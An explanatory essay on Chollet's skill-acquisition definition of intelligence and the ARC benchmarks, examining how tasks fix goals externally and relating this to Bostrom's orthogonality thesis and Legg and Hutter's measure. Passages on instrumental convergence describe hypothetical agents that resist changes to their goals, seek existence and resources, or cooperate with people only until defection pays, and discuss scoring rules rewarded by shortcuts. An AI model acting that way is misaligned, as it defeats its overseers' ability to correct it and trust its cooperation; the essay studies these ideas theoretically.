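# Externally specified tasks in Chollet's measure of intelligence and the ARC benchmarks

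## Intelligence, goals and the orthogonality thesis

The designer of any intelligence test chooses the tasks and decides what counts as success, regardless of what the test-taker wants. A machine's high score therefore leaves open what goals it would pursue if left to itself. On one influential view, we can infer almost nothing about those goals from the score alone, because intelligence and goals can vary independently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view its standard wording in 2012 and called it the orthogonality thesis, after the geometrical term for axes at right angles.

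In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. By this definition, if two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilful is the more intelligent. Chollet offers this as a useful definition, not the only valid one. With the paper he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. In 2026 the series moved from puzzles to small games whose rules and aims the player has to discover, as described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet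 co-founded. In all of these tests, people other than the test-taker decide what counts as success.

### Four things called a goal

In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn it but badly wants candy. The teacher offers fifty cents' worth of candy for playing one game a week and the same amount again if the child wins, and plays at a level the child can beat with effort. The child therefore plays and tries to win.

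In chess, "the goal" can mean checkmate, the task's success condition, which the rules fix regardless of who is playing. The equivalent in an ARC puzzle is the correct output grid, and in an ARC-AGI-3 game it is the win condition, the state that ends a level in success.

Suppose the teacher also keeps score, recording one point for each win. The score and the success condition usually agree, but a child who secretly puts a captured queen back on the board may get the point without having won a game of chess. In Chollet's formalism, the score is likewise a number that the task assigns to a response.

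The teacher set all this up to get the child to learn chess and perhaps to love it. This is the evaluator's purpose, and it appears in neither the rules nor the tally. Chollet similarly built ARC as a measure that would steer research towards flexible, general AI. A system could solve every ARC puzzle without sharing that purpose or having any information about it.

A final goal is something a person pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something they pursue as a means to something else. The child's final goal is candy (or, strictly, the pleasure of eating it), and winning is an instrumental goal.

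MacIntyre points out that as long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat whenever cheating will work, and no reason not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* distinguishes learning to win from learning to play well, since the candy is enough to motivate only the winning. A teacher who looked only at the tally of wins could not tell this child from one who loves the game.

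Many definitions of intelligence don't distinguish an agent's own aims from success conditions that an experimenter gives it. Chollet quotes the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who summarized some seventy definitions by describing intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The goals in that phrase could be of either kind. The difference hardly matters for ranking agents by ability, but it matters a great deal for predicting what an agent will do after the experiment.

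### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that an agent of nearly any degree of intelligence could, in principle, have nearly any final goal, including one that people would find absurd. His examples include an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate decimals of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

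The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The definition deliberately covers only how well an agent finds means to its ends, not whether those ends are sensible. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man might still plan flawlessly around the preference and would then be highly intelligent by this definition.

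He treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. The thesis therefore requires neither moral scepticism nor the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that belief cannot motivate action without desire, although Hume's view would support it. Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that defining intelligence to exclude a paperclip-maker would not change the agent's abilities.

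Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means are useful for almost any final goal. These include staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, reasoning better, and having better technology and more resources. Agents with very different final goals may therefore behave alike for long periods. For example, a child who plays chess for candy, one who plays for praise and one who plays to humiliate an older brother all have reason to study openings.

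This makes it hard to infer final goals from behaviour. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, suggests a rough criterion for having a goal: the agent brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that criterion, any strong chess player has checkmate as a goal. But the criterion does not distinguish a player who wants checkmate from one who wants the candy given for winning. To tell them apart, an observer has to change what winning leads to, for example by taking away the candy and seeing who still plays. A test with a fixed scoring rule does not include that experiment. Bostrom makes the same point with an agent that wants only digits of pi. It may work peacefully with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits, and will stop when it expects more from doing otherwise.

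### Possible, buildable, no more likely to be good

People use the term "orthogonality thesis" for different claims. The weakest is that a highly intelligent agent could exist with nearly any final goal. A stronger version adds that people could build such agents, and a still stronger one is that greater intelligence does not make good goals more likely. Evidence for one version may not support a stronger one.

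The possibility claim has the best support. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip people made. People would not find it especially hard to work out how to make a great many. They would ask which plans produce the most paperclips, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would ask the same thing. If people can plan well for pay, the planning itself does not depend on why the planner wants the result. Similarly, the candy gives the child a reason to look for good moves without changing which moves are good. Yudkowsky also defends a strong form of the thesis, on which an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself. The thought experiment alone cannot establish this, since a paid planner never has to keep wanting paperclips for their own sake after reflecting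 on that desire.

The orthogonality thesis needs qualification even as a claim about what is possible. Armstrong says it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent. Yudkowsky adds that the thesis concerns the whole space of possible designs, so some particular designs may accommodate only some goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) finds an ambiguity in the words "can freely vary". They might mean that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is viable in any environment, or only that each pairing is viable in some environment. The second reading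 is much easier to accept, because an environment that penalizes a goal severely enough may not let an intelligent agent keep it.

Armstrong gives the fullest defence of the claim that people could build such agents. He assumes that people can build human-level AI and looks for ways to give it unusual goals. Some designs contain an explicit utility function, a rule that ranks outcomes, and a programmer could swap one rule for another. Humans have an enormous range of motives, and an AI modelled on people could presumably have any goal that some person has had. A third method copies the situation of a man with a gun to his head, who will use his full ability on almost any task the gunman sets. A program that contained both the gunman and the hostage would, as a whole, pursue the gunman's goal.

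For machines far above human level, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a system that only answers questions about the consequences of actions, and answers them accurately. If a modest agent with any goal can ask the oracle which action best serves that goal, the two together form a superintelligence with that goal. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore deny that anyone could build an oracle. Armstrong thinks this is hard to accept, but a critic who believes that foresight and aims are inseparable might accept it, so the argument depends on the intuition that prediction can be separated from wanting.

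Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligent machines would converge on a few goals, perhaps moral ones. He says their builders would have aims of their own and every reason to prevent this. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be "before it started feeding the hungry". The example counts against the idea that skill alone produces benevolence, but it is weaker against an opponent who thinks that aims change through broad understanding, which a chess computer lacks. Armstrong says that his arguments raise the likelihood of the thesis for agents people could build but do not prove it. Bostrom also warns that giving a superintelligent agent any particular goal, including one that respects human beings, may be hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

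The claim about likelihood matters most in practice but has the least direct support. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states flatly that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". Bostrom concludes more mildly that people cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values they associate with wisdom, such as curiosity or concern for others. If intelligent agents with bad goals are possible and can be built, then intelligence does not guarantee good goals. But the two could still be related in the systems people actually make, depending on how they make them, and Armstrong expects real designers to aim for a narrow range of possible goals.

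MacIntyre, for example, hopes that a child who plays chess for candy will in time come to value what only chess can offer, a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. From then on, a child who cheats will be cheating himself. If most children change in this way, skill at chess and love of chess rise together, and a good record of wins becomes some evidence of love for the game, though a brilliant young player could still care only about candy.

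Bostrom allows that people's final goals shift like this, but he argues that agents in general have a reason to resist it, since an agent that changes its goal is less likely to achieve the one it has now. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi does not want people to die, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill them. But this reason applies only to an agent that sees the change coming and can prevent it, and a seven-year-old with a chessboard is hardly in that position.

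*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that scenarios in which a superintelligence turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic, because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems right about animals, and Bostrom would expect evolved aliens to care about food, injury and offspring too. This dependence is a reason not to treat intelligence and values as unrelated where evolution produced both. But refuting the possibility claim would also require showing that no other process could produce intelligence, and the evolutionary history of organisms does not settle that.

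### Which intelligence?

A different objection concerns the meaning of "intelligence". *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses Müller and Cannon's criticism of the argument that AI threatens human existence. One premise is about general intelligence, a collection of cognitive abilities at or above the human level in every relevant respect. Another premise, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. If the two differ, the premises do not together support the conclusion. Defenders can try to restate either premise so that both use the same notion, but they then have to defend the restated premise.

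Chollet's definition needs the same care, because skill-acquisition efficiency is not obviously either of these. He says that when a person plays chess at a high level, one can safely conclude that the person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used general abilities to learn it. One cannot conclude this about a program that plays equally well, since the intelligence may have been that of the programmers. So a program can be excellent at finding means to one end, checkmate, and show no intelligence in Chollet's sense. Observers infer motives from a chess score in much the same way, by relying on what they know about children and candy, and they lack such knowledge about machines too.

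## Where goals enter Chollet's formal definition

Chollet's formal definition separates a chess program from the process that produced it. A learner writes a program for a task, the program responds to situations, and the task scores the responses. The learner's intelligence is then, roughly, how little information it needs to write programs that score well on tasks that matter. Goals seem to enter this definition in two places, what counts as scoring well and which tasks matter, and someone other than the learner chooses both.

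### The task, the learner and the program

The formalism consists of strings of zeros and ones and of programs that act on them, all running on one fixed universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). A task has four parts:

- a state, such as how a game of chess stands at the moment;
- a rule that generates a situation from the state, such as the position a player sees;
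- a scoring function, which takes the situation, the response and the state and returns a score and some feedback;
- a rule that updates the state after each response.

The score is a single number for how appropriate the response was. The feedback is what the learner receives, which may be the score itself, part of it, information about earlier responses, or nothing. A task can therefore have a definite goal that the feedback doesn't reveal to the learner. In the chess lessons, the teacher's tally is the score and the teacher's remarks to the child are the feedback, so there is still a scoring function if the teacher keeps the tally but says nothing.

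Chollet calls the learner an intelligent system. It has a state, a rule for updating that state, and a generator that writes skill programs. A skill program takes a situation and returns a response, and it may have a working memory. He describes the program as a frozen version of what the system can do at one moment, including its ability to adapt within the task. For example, the algorithm that trains a neural network on a game is an intelligent system, and the finished network is a skill program. For an ARC puzzle, the system is a program-writing engine, and the skill program is its solution to that puzzle.

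The system learns during a training phase, which repeats these steps:

1. The task generates a situation.
2. The system writes a skill program without seeing that situation.
3. The skill program responds to the situation.
4. The scoring function gives the response a score and returns feedback.
5. The system updates its state from the situation, the response and the feedback.
6. The task updates its own state.

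When the task ends the training phase, the intelligent system generates a final skill program. In the evaluation phase, that program responds to new situations without further input from the system. The scoring function still scores its responses, but the feedback goes unused. The program's skill is its average total score over all the ways the evaluation could go. Chollet warns against comparing this to a child taking a school test, because the child keeps thinking during the test. He would represent a school test as more training with blank feedback.

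Chollet therefore attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that wrote it. For simplicity, the system starts each task with a blank state and only its built-in knowledge, though Chollet says the scheme could be extended to learning over a lifetime. In the simple version, any aim that lasted from one task to the next would have to be part of the system's original design.

### Generalization difficulty, priors and experience

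To measure how efficiently a system learns, Chollet needs a way to quantify knowledge, which he takes from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Relative complexity, H(s₁ | s₂), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s₁ when given s₂ as input. Programs are also strings, so relative complexity can measure how much one program helps in writing another.

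The definition also needs a threshold, θ, the level of skill at which a program counts as solving the task. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches θ in the evaluation, and TrainSol the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Generalization difficulty (GD) is then

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

GD is zero if the simplest program that fits the training also passes the evaluation, and close to one if that program is almost no help. Chollet describes GD as the fraction of the solution that TrainSol "explains", but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained, and he uses GD in that sense.

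Chollet illustrates this with labeled points on a line. A learner trains on two of them, −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both, but it fails on a third point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the third point right. The shortest program that fits the training points leaves out information that is useful for the new one.

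In a footnote about education, he argues that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest behaviour that would have maximised their candy so far would not be well educated and would cope badly with new situations. MacIntyre's example of the chess pupil is very similar, but it concerns what the child wants rather than what the child will be ready for.

The final formula uses a version of GD that also supplies the system as it was before training, IS₀:

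GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

Without this change, developers could write the answer into the system in advance and let it pass for generalization. The definition counts built-in knowledge separately, as priors (P):

P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)) / H(Sol)

Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long and someone who has the initial system needs only another 80 bits to write it. P is then 0.2. Only knowledge relevant to the task raises P. A chess learner that also contains an encyclopaedia of botany has almost the same P for chess as one that doesn't, differing only by the few extra bits needed to locate the useful part.

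Experience (E) does the same for what the system receives in training, round by round:

E = Σₜ (H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)) / H(Sol)

Here ISₜ is the system at round t, and dataₜ is the situation, response and feedback of that round. In the example, suppose the first round's data would cut the missing 80 bits to 50, which adds 0.3 to E. A system that learns all of it starts the next round at 50, so repeating the same data adds nothing. A system that learns none of it starts again at 80, so the repeat adds another 0.3. Chollet sums over rounds so that every repetition a slow learner needs adds to E. P cannot exceed one, but P + E can if the system learns slowly. P + E can also stay below one, because the system may pass the threshold with a program other than the shortest one.

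### The formula and an invented example

In the version with a fixed threshold, which Chollet calls the sufficient case, the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is

I = average over tasks in the scope of { ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) }

C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in one training phase, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula after which the system writes a program that reaches θ, so a system that reaches θ half the time gets about half the credit. The task value, ω, is the weight the evaluator gives to reaching the threshold on that task. A second version, the optimal case, replaces the threshold with the best skill the system can reach. Chollet finds the first version more useful in most cases, because people who apply AI usually want adequate performance at low cost.

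GD, P and E all have H(Sol) as their denominator, so it cancels in the ratio. The ratio is then the number of bits that neither the training solution nor the initial system supplies, divided by the number of relevant bits that the system got from its designers and its training. Built-in knowledge lowers the result in two ways, by raising P and by lowering GD. The formula leaves out computing time, energy and danger, though Chollet suggests that other researchers might add them where they matter.

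In an invented example, two systems, A and B, each learn a card game and a delivery route. The threshold is 1, each system has a single curriculum that is certain to succeed, and GD is 0.6 throughout. The systems differ only in how much information they need. P + E is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B on the card game, and 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B on the delivery route.

| | Card game: GD / (P + E) | Delivery route: GD / (P + E) | Intelligence, equal values | Intelligence, route valued double |
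|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| System B | 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

A is the more intelligent system if the evaluator values both tasks at 1, but B is if the evaluator raises the value of the delivery route to 2. The order changes as soon as the route is worth more than 1.2 times as much as the card game. It changes only because the evaluator values the tasks differently, since neither system has learned anything or changed its goals.

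A system that needed less information on every task would rank as more intelligent under any positive weights, other things being equal. But when two systems have different strengths, we can use the formula to compare their intelligence only after someone has decided how much each task is worth.

### Who supplies the goals

The scoring function, which the learner does not choose, sets the goal within a task. Suppose the scoring function for chess were reversed so that the checkmated player wins, while the board, pieces and legal moves stayed the same. A program that plays ordinary chess superbly would then have almost no skill at the task.

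The formalism also has no separate term for the success condition that the score is supposed to track. By its definition of skill, the child who cheats with the captured queen and gets the point has played well. Chollet writes that once people settle on an objective, the process they use to meet it, whether a training algorithm or human research, tends to take every available shortcut. His remedy is to test for generality, which makes some shortcuts useless but does not correct a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing.

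The task value function sets the goal across tasks by weighting each one. Chollet says this function supplies the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give high value to tasks that matter to people and none to tasks that do not. Chollet also calls the threshold θ subjective, and it can affect a ranking just as the weights can.

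Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives an example that shows this, though Chen means it as an objection. One student learns fast and slows down after mastering 90 per cent of a subject, while another starts slowly but is the faster of the two from that point on. Chen concludes that Chollet's definition presupposes a constant rate of learning, but the formula adds up all the experience a system needs to reach the threshold, however unevenly it learns. A low threshold favours the first student and a very high one may favour the second, so which student counts as more intelligent can depend on the threshold somebody chooses. Chollet accepts this and says that a fair comparison needs a fixed threshold that both systems can reach.

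Some critics regard such choices as unavoidable. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They argue that definitions of artificial general intelligence always depend on views about what is worthwhile, and that the people who write them often fail to say so. *Making Intelligence* (2022) makes a similar case about the tasks that researchers select for machine-learning benchmarks. Chollet is fairly open about his values, since they appear in the formula as ω and readers can dispute them there. However, the formula does not settle who should choose those values.

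Chollet assumes that the intelligent system (IS) has a "goal" (the quotation marks are his), which is to write programs that would have done well in past situations, will do well in the next one, and would do well in any other that the task might produce. He adds: "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal."

The assumption is harmless for a training algorithm, because programmers wrote the algorithm to improve the score. It matters more for a learner with its own aims. MacIntyre's pupil may refuse to play chess without candy. No curriculum then leads to a good skill program, so chess contributes nothing to the child's measured intelligence, just as if the child were unable to learn it. If the teacher offers candy again, the child's measured intelligence goes up, although the child is no better at learning.

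The definition also does not distinguish between willing learners by their motives. A system that writes good programs because it likes the task gets the same score as one that does so to please its owners or to gain access to something else, provided each uses the same information. Any of these systems could have a final goal in its initial state, but P counts only knowledge that helps with the task, so a goal unrelated to the task would hardly change the score. Chollet left motives out of the model and might have found that they affect how well a system learns if he had included them, so the omission alone cannot settle anything about the orthogonality thesis.

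*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares definitions of artificial general intelligence and reaches a related verdict. One criterion is whether a definition takes an explicit position on autonomy, and Chollet's gets a middling mark. Readers can infer that his definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, but he does not state whether intelligence requires anything more than performing tasks on request. The marks are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones says that others still need to test the scheme. Chollet's formalism supports this mark, however, because every task in it comes with a scoring function.

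### Legg and Hutter's alternative

Legg and Hutter had faced the same question about motive in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and answered it differently. They grant that an agent with no objective, or no wish to act on one, might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but argue that nobody could observe this intelligence and that it would make no practical difference. They therefore require the agent to have a goal, and ask how it would know what the goal is. Building it in would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining it in words would require too much of the agent, since explanation does not work well even with a dog.

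Their solution is a reward, a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. The agent acts on an environment, which returns an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. This goal is fixed in the narrow sense that the agent always seeks reward, just as a dog in training always wants treats. It is flexible in a broader sense because the environment's designer decides what earns the reward, such as rolling over or fetching a stick.

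In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins turn out to be heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice and switch to zero or two. The player wants money throughout, and the environment determines which guess is the best way to get it.

Legg and Hutter thus stipulate the motive that Chollet leaves unmodelled. In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, because their formula, too, contains no term for what the agent wants. It takes an agent π and adds up the reward that π can expect:

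Υ(π) = Σ over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the expected total reward, and K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of the environment, which Chollet calls H. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. An agent that acts at random also gets a score, usually a low one, though nobody would say it is trying to maximise anything.

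The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter think a good measure should reward agents, on average, for reasoning this way. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the mathematics.

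Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require anyone to decide what each task is worth, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "non-anthropocentric". But the formula still favors simple goals. The description of an environment includes the rule for when rewards arrive, so, other things being equal, a goal that is complicated to describe gets less weight. Much of what people care about is complicated to describe. Legg and Hutter replace the evaluator's preference for certain tasks with a general preference for simplicity, which also needs to be justified.

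The two measures also treat difficulty and built-in knowledge differently. Legg and Hutter weight each environment only by its complexity, though a complex environment can be trivially easy, as in their example of one that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Chollet's formula includes difficulty directly, as GD. It also lowers a system's score for built-in knowledge, while Legg and Hutter's measure does not.

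### Why Chollet measures against human tasks

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence. He begins with the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can do better than chance only by suiting some kinds of problem more than others. Chollet acknowledges that the theorem gives every problem equal weight, while the problems in our universe are not uniformly distributed. Legg and Hutter do not weight their environments equally either, so the theorem alone does not refute them.

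Chollet relies more on an analogy with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. Yet the fittest person alive could not survive on the surface of Venus or at the bottom of the sea. Human bodies are general only across the things that human bodies do, and Chollet thinks the same is true of human minds. People are good at navigation puzzles in two dimensions, worse at them in three, and unable to solve them in four.

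Chollet's sharper example is the travelling salesman problem. People are close to perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When the task is to find the longest route through the same points, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. Only the goal has changed, so for humans, at least, the ability to pursue a goal depends partly on which goal it is.

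Chollet also has practical reasons for limiting his measure to human tasks. Psychologists check an intelligence test by seeing whether it predicts things people value, such as success at school, so a test's validity depends on human values. People also recognise intelligence mainly where it resembles their own, and tend to overlook it in, for example, an octopus's camouflage. He says human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully approach for now, though he does not deny that very different kinds of intelligence could exist or be valuable.

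Chen correctly objects that this makes the definition anthropocentric, a feature Chollet openly defends. If an evaluator gives a task a value of zero, the task drops out of the score, even though a system that excels at it is just as capable as before. This omission may be acceptable when comparing machines with people, but it would be a serious gap when judging what an unfamiliar machine could do.

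### Does the mathematics work?

Gurevich's *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) examines Chollet's formalism in a dialogue with a former student called Quisani. Gurevich likes much of Chollet's paper and regards skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. He finds the mathematics unconvincing and "not even sound in a sense".

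His main objection concerns the choice of programming language. The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the language, but a translator between two languages has a fixed length, so the two lengths differ by at most a constant. Chollet therefore treats complexity as independent of the machine, up to that constant. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and GD is a ratio. Suppose that in one language the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 100, so GD is 0.01. If every program is a million bits longer in another language, GD becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1. Changing the language alone has turned a task that required hardly any generalization into one of nearly maximal difficulty.

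The problem also affects the rest of the formula. P and E depend on differences between complexities, and in Gurevich's example the extra million bits cancel in those differences. If the system drew 50 relevant bits from its priors and experience, the task's contribution is 1/50, or 0.02, in the first language and about 20,000 in the second, because H(Sol) cancels. Worse, every task in the second language has nearly the same numerator, so the distinction between easy and hard generalization almost disappears.

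Quisani suggests fixing one language with as little as possible built into it. Gurevich agrees that this would work in principle, but points out that algorithmic complexity is uncomputable and that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it. A program can keep finding shorter descriptions of a string, but there is no general way to tell how far it still is from the shortest. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their measure has the same limitation. Chollet hopes that a computable approximation of his formula could serve as a target for AI developers. Gurevich's result does not rule out a useful substitute, but the substitute would not be guaranteed to be close to the original.

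*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses a related quantity, the complexity of reaching a given performance on a task when a model is already available, which is also uncomputable. Unlike Chollet's measure, it is a length rather than a ratio, so changing the machine shifts it by a constant and cannot move it from one end of a fixed scale to the other. The paper is not a reply to Chollet, but it suggests that part of his problem comes from using a ratio.

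How much this objection matters depends on what the formula is for. Nobody could use the formula to calculate the intelligence of a real system. Gurevich notes that Chollet proves no theorems, and thinks that the approach does not really depend on algorithmic information theory, which can serve as inspiration instead. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts the ratio of new skill to knowledge and experience, and says its terms could be quantified in other ways. The objection also doesn't change the role of goals, because under any measure of complexity somebody still has to write the scoring function, assign the task values and assume that the system is trying.

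Chen's strongest objection is to the concept rather than the algebra. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, which under Chollet's definition would make people less intelligent as they grow up. Adults also know more, which counts against them in Chollet's formula. Chollet could accept this result because he separates intelligence from skill, but it differs greatly from how most people use the word "intelligence". Chen also objects that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, but this misreads Chollet, whose formula lowers a system's score for using more relevant training data.

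Gurevich also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his opinion. Valiant accepted that Chollet has a model and asked, "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" Chollet had promised something more modest, a useful guide for research and for designing tests. When he built such a test, ARC, he did not try to calculate the formula and instead scored each system by the fraction of the puzzles it solves.

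## Goals shown by example in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Test-takers have to work out the goal of each ARC puzzle from a few solved examples. In captions that test-takers don't see, Chollet gives the "implicit goal" of one puzzle as completing a symmetrical pattern, and of another as finding the object that appears most often.

Each example is a pair of grids, an input and an output. A grid has between 1 and 30 cells on each side, and each cell has one of ten colours. A task has 3.3 example pairs on average and usually one test input. The test-taker has to build the output for that input, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. The answer counts only if every cell matches the designer's answer. Chollet allowed three attempts, and after each one the test-taker learned only whether it was right.

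The original set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks. Chollet published 800 of them and kept 200 private so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, because developers could have reverse-engineered a program that generated them.

### A puzzle with more than one rule

The following invented puzzle uses grids one cell high, which the format permits. G stands for a grey cell, R for a red one and a dot for a black one.

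| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | G G G · G · · | R R R · G · · |
| Example 2 | · G G · · G · | · R R · · G · |
| Example 3 | G G G G · G G | R R R R · G G |
| Test | G · G G G · · | ? |

One test-taker notices that the longest bar always turns red. Another notices that the leftmost bar always turns red. Both are right about all three examples, because the longest bar happens to be on the left each time, but they give different answers to the test:

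- Recolour the longest bar: G · R R R · ·
- Recolour the leftmost bar: R · G G G · ·

Both rules are short and sensible. Whether the correct test-taker is the one who chose the longest bar or the one who chose the leftmost depends on which rule the designer had in mind, even though each person's reasoning is the same either way. The puzzle's goal therefore depends partly on what the designer intended, which the examples don't fully reveal.

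Chollet allowed three attempts partly because some tasks might be "slightly ambiguous", and partly because people make mistakes when filling in a grid. A careful test-taker could submit both answers to the bar puzzle and solve it whichever rule the designer meant. Chollet also suggested a better format, in which the test-taker could keep asking for new inputs, propose an output for each and receive feedback. The score would depend on how much feedback the test-taker needed before giving reliably correct answers. In the bar puzzle, one new input with the longest bar on the right would be enough to tell the two rules apart.

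However, more examples can't rule out every alternative. The rule "turn every grey cell in the first four columns red" also fits all three examples, though few people would consider it. For the test input it gives R · R R G · ·, which leaves the long bar part red and part grey.

### Core Knowledge

People overlook the column rule because they see each bar as one object. Psychologists use the term Core Knowledge for basic assumptions of this kind, which humans seem to have from birth. ARC relies on four groups of them:

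- **Objects.** Cells that touch or share a colour can form an object. An object continues to exist when something covers part of it, and can affect another object by touching it.
- **Goal-directedness.** Some changes are easiest to understand as the result of an intention.
- **Numbers.** Test-takers can count, compare, sort, add and subtract small quantities, up to about ten.
- **Geometry and topology.** These include lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside a boundary.

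The goal-directedness prior can apply to still pictures because people can treat an input and its output as the start and end of an intentional process. In one task, a line grows across the grid, turns when it meets an obstacle and takes an efficient path to a target. People can describe this path quickly by saying that the line "is trying to reach the target", though nobody thinks the line wants anything. Chollet says this prior is probably useful but may not be strictly necessary. The goal it concerns is attributed to a figure in the puzzle, not to the test-taker.

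These priors limit ARC to rules that people find natural, and testing on people limits it further. Chollet checked that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each original task. The ARC Prize Foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained participants to make sure people could solve every task. Solving a task means giving the designer's answer, so these checks favour tasks in which other people arrive at the designer's rule. An ARC score therefore depends partly on whether a system tends to infer the same rules as people.

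The list of priors is not as complete as Chollet intended. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, point out that several tasks use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which the list leaves out. Some tasks use multiplication, which is not on the list but can be derived from addition. If multiplication is allowed for that reason, it is unclear why division and prime numbers would not be. Chollet said that psychologists had not settled what knowledge is innate and that ARC might not capture it correctly.

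### Programming by demonstration

Chollet hoped in 2019 that a human-level ARC solver would be useful far beyond the puzzles. People could program it to do a complex task by giving it a handful of examples instead of instructions. He also expected it to be easy to work with, because it would readily understand what people showed it and produce "behavior that is in line with human expectations".

Chollet gave two reasons. First, people's scores on intelligence tests, which resemble ARC, predict how well they do at other mental tasks. Second, a solver that started from the same basic assumptions as people should be able to handle roughly the same range of problems. He called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them to AI pioneer Allen Newell's 1973 hope that progress in chess would lead to progress in broad cognitive abilities. Chollet thought his claims were especially likely to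 prove wrong if ARC could be solved by unintelligent shortcuts.

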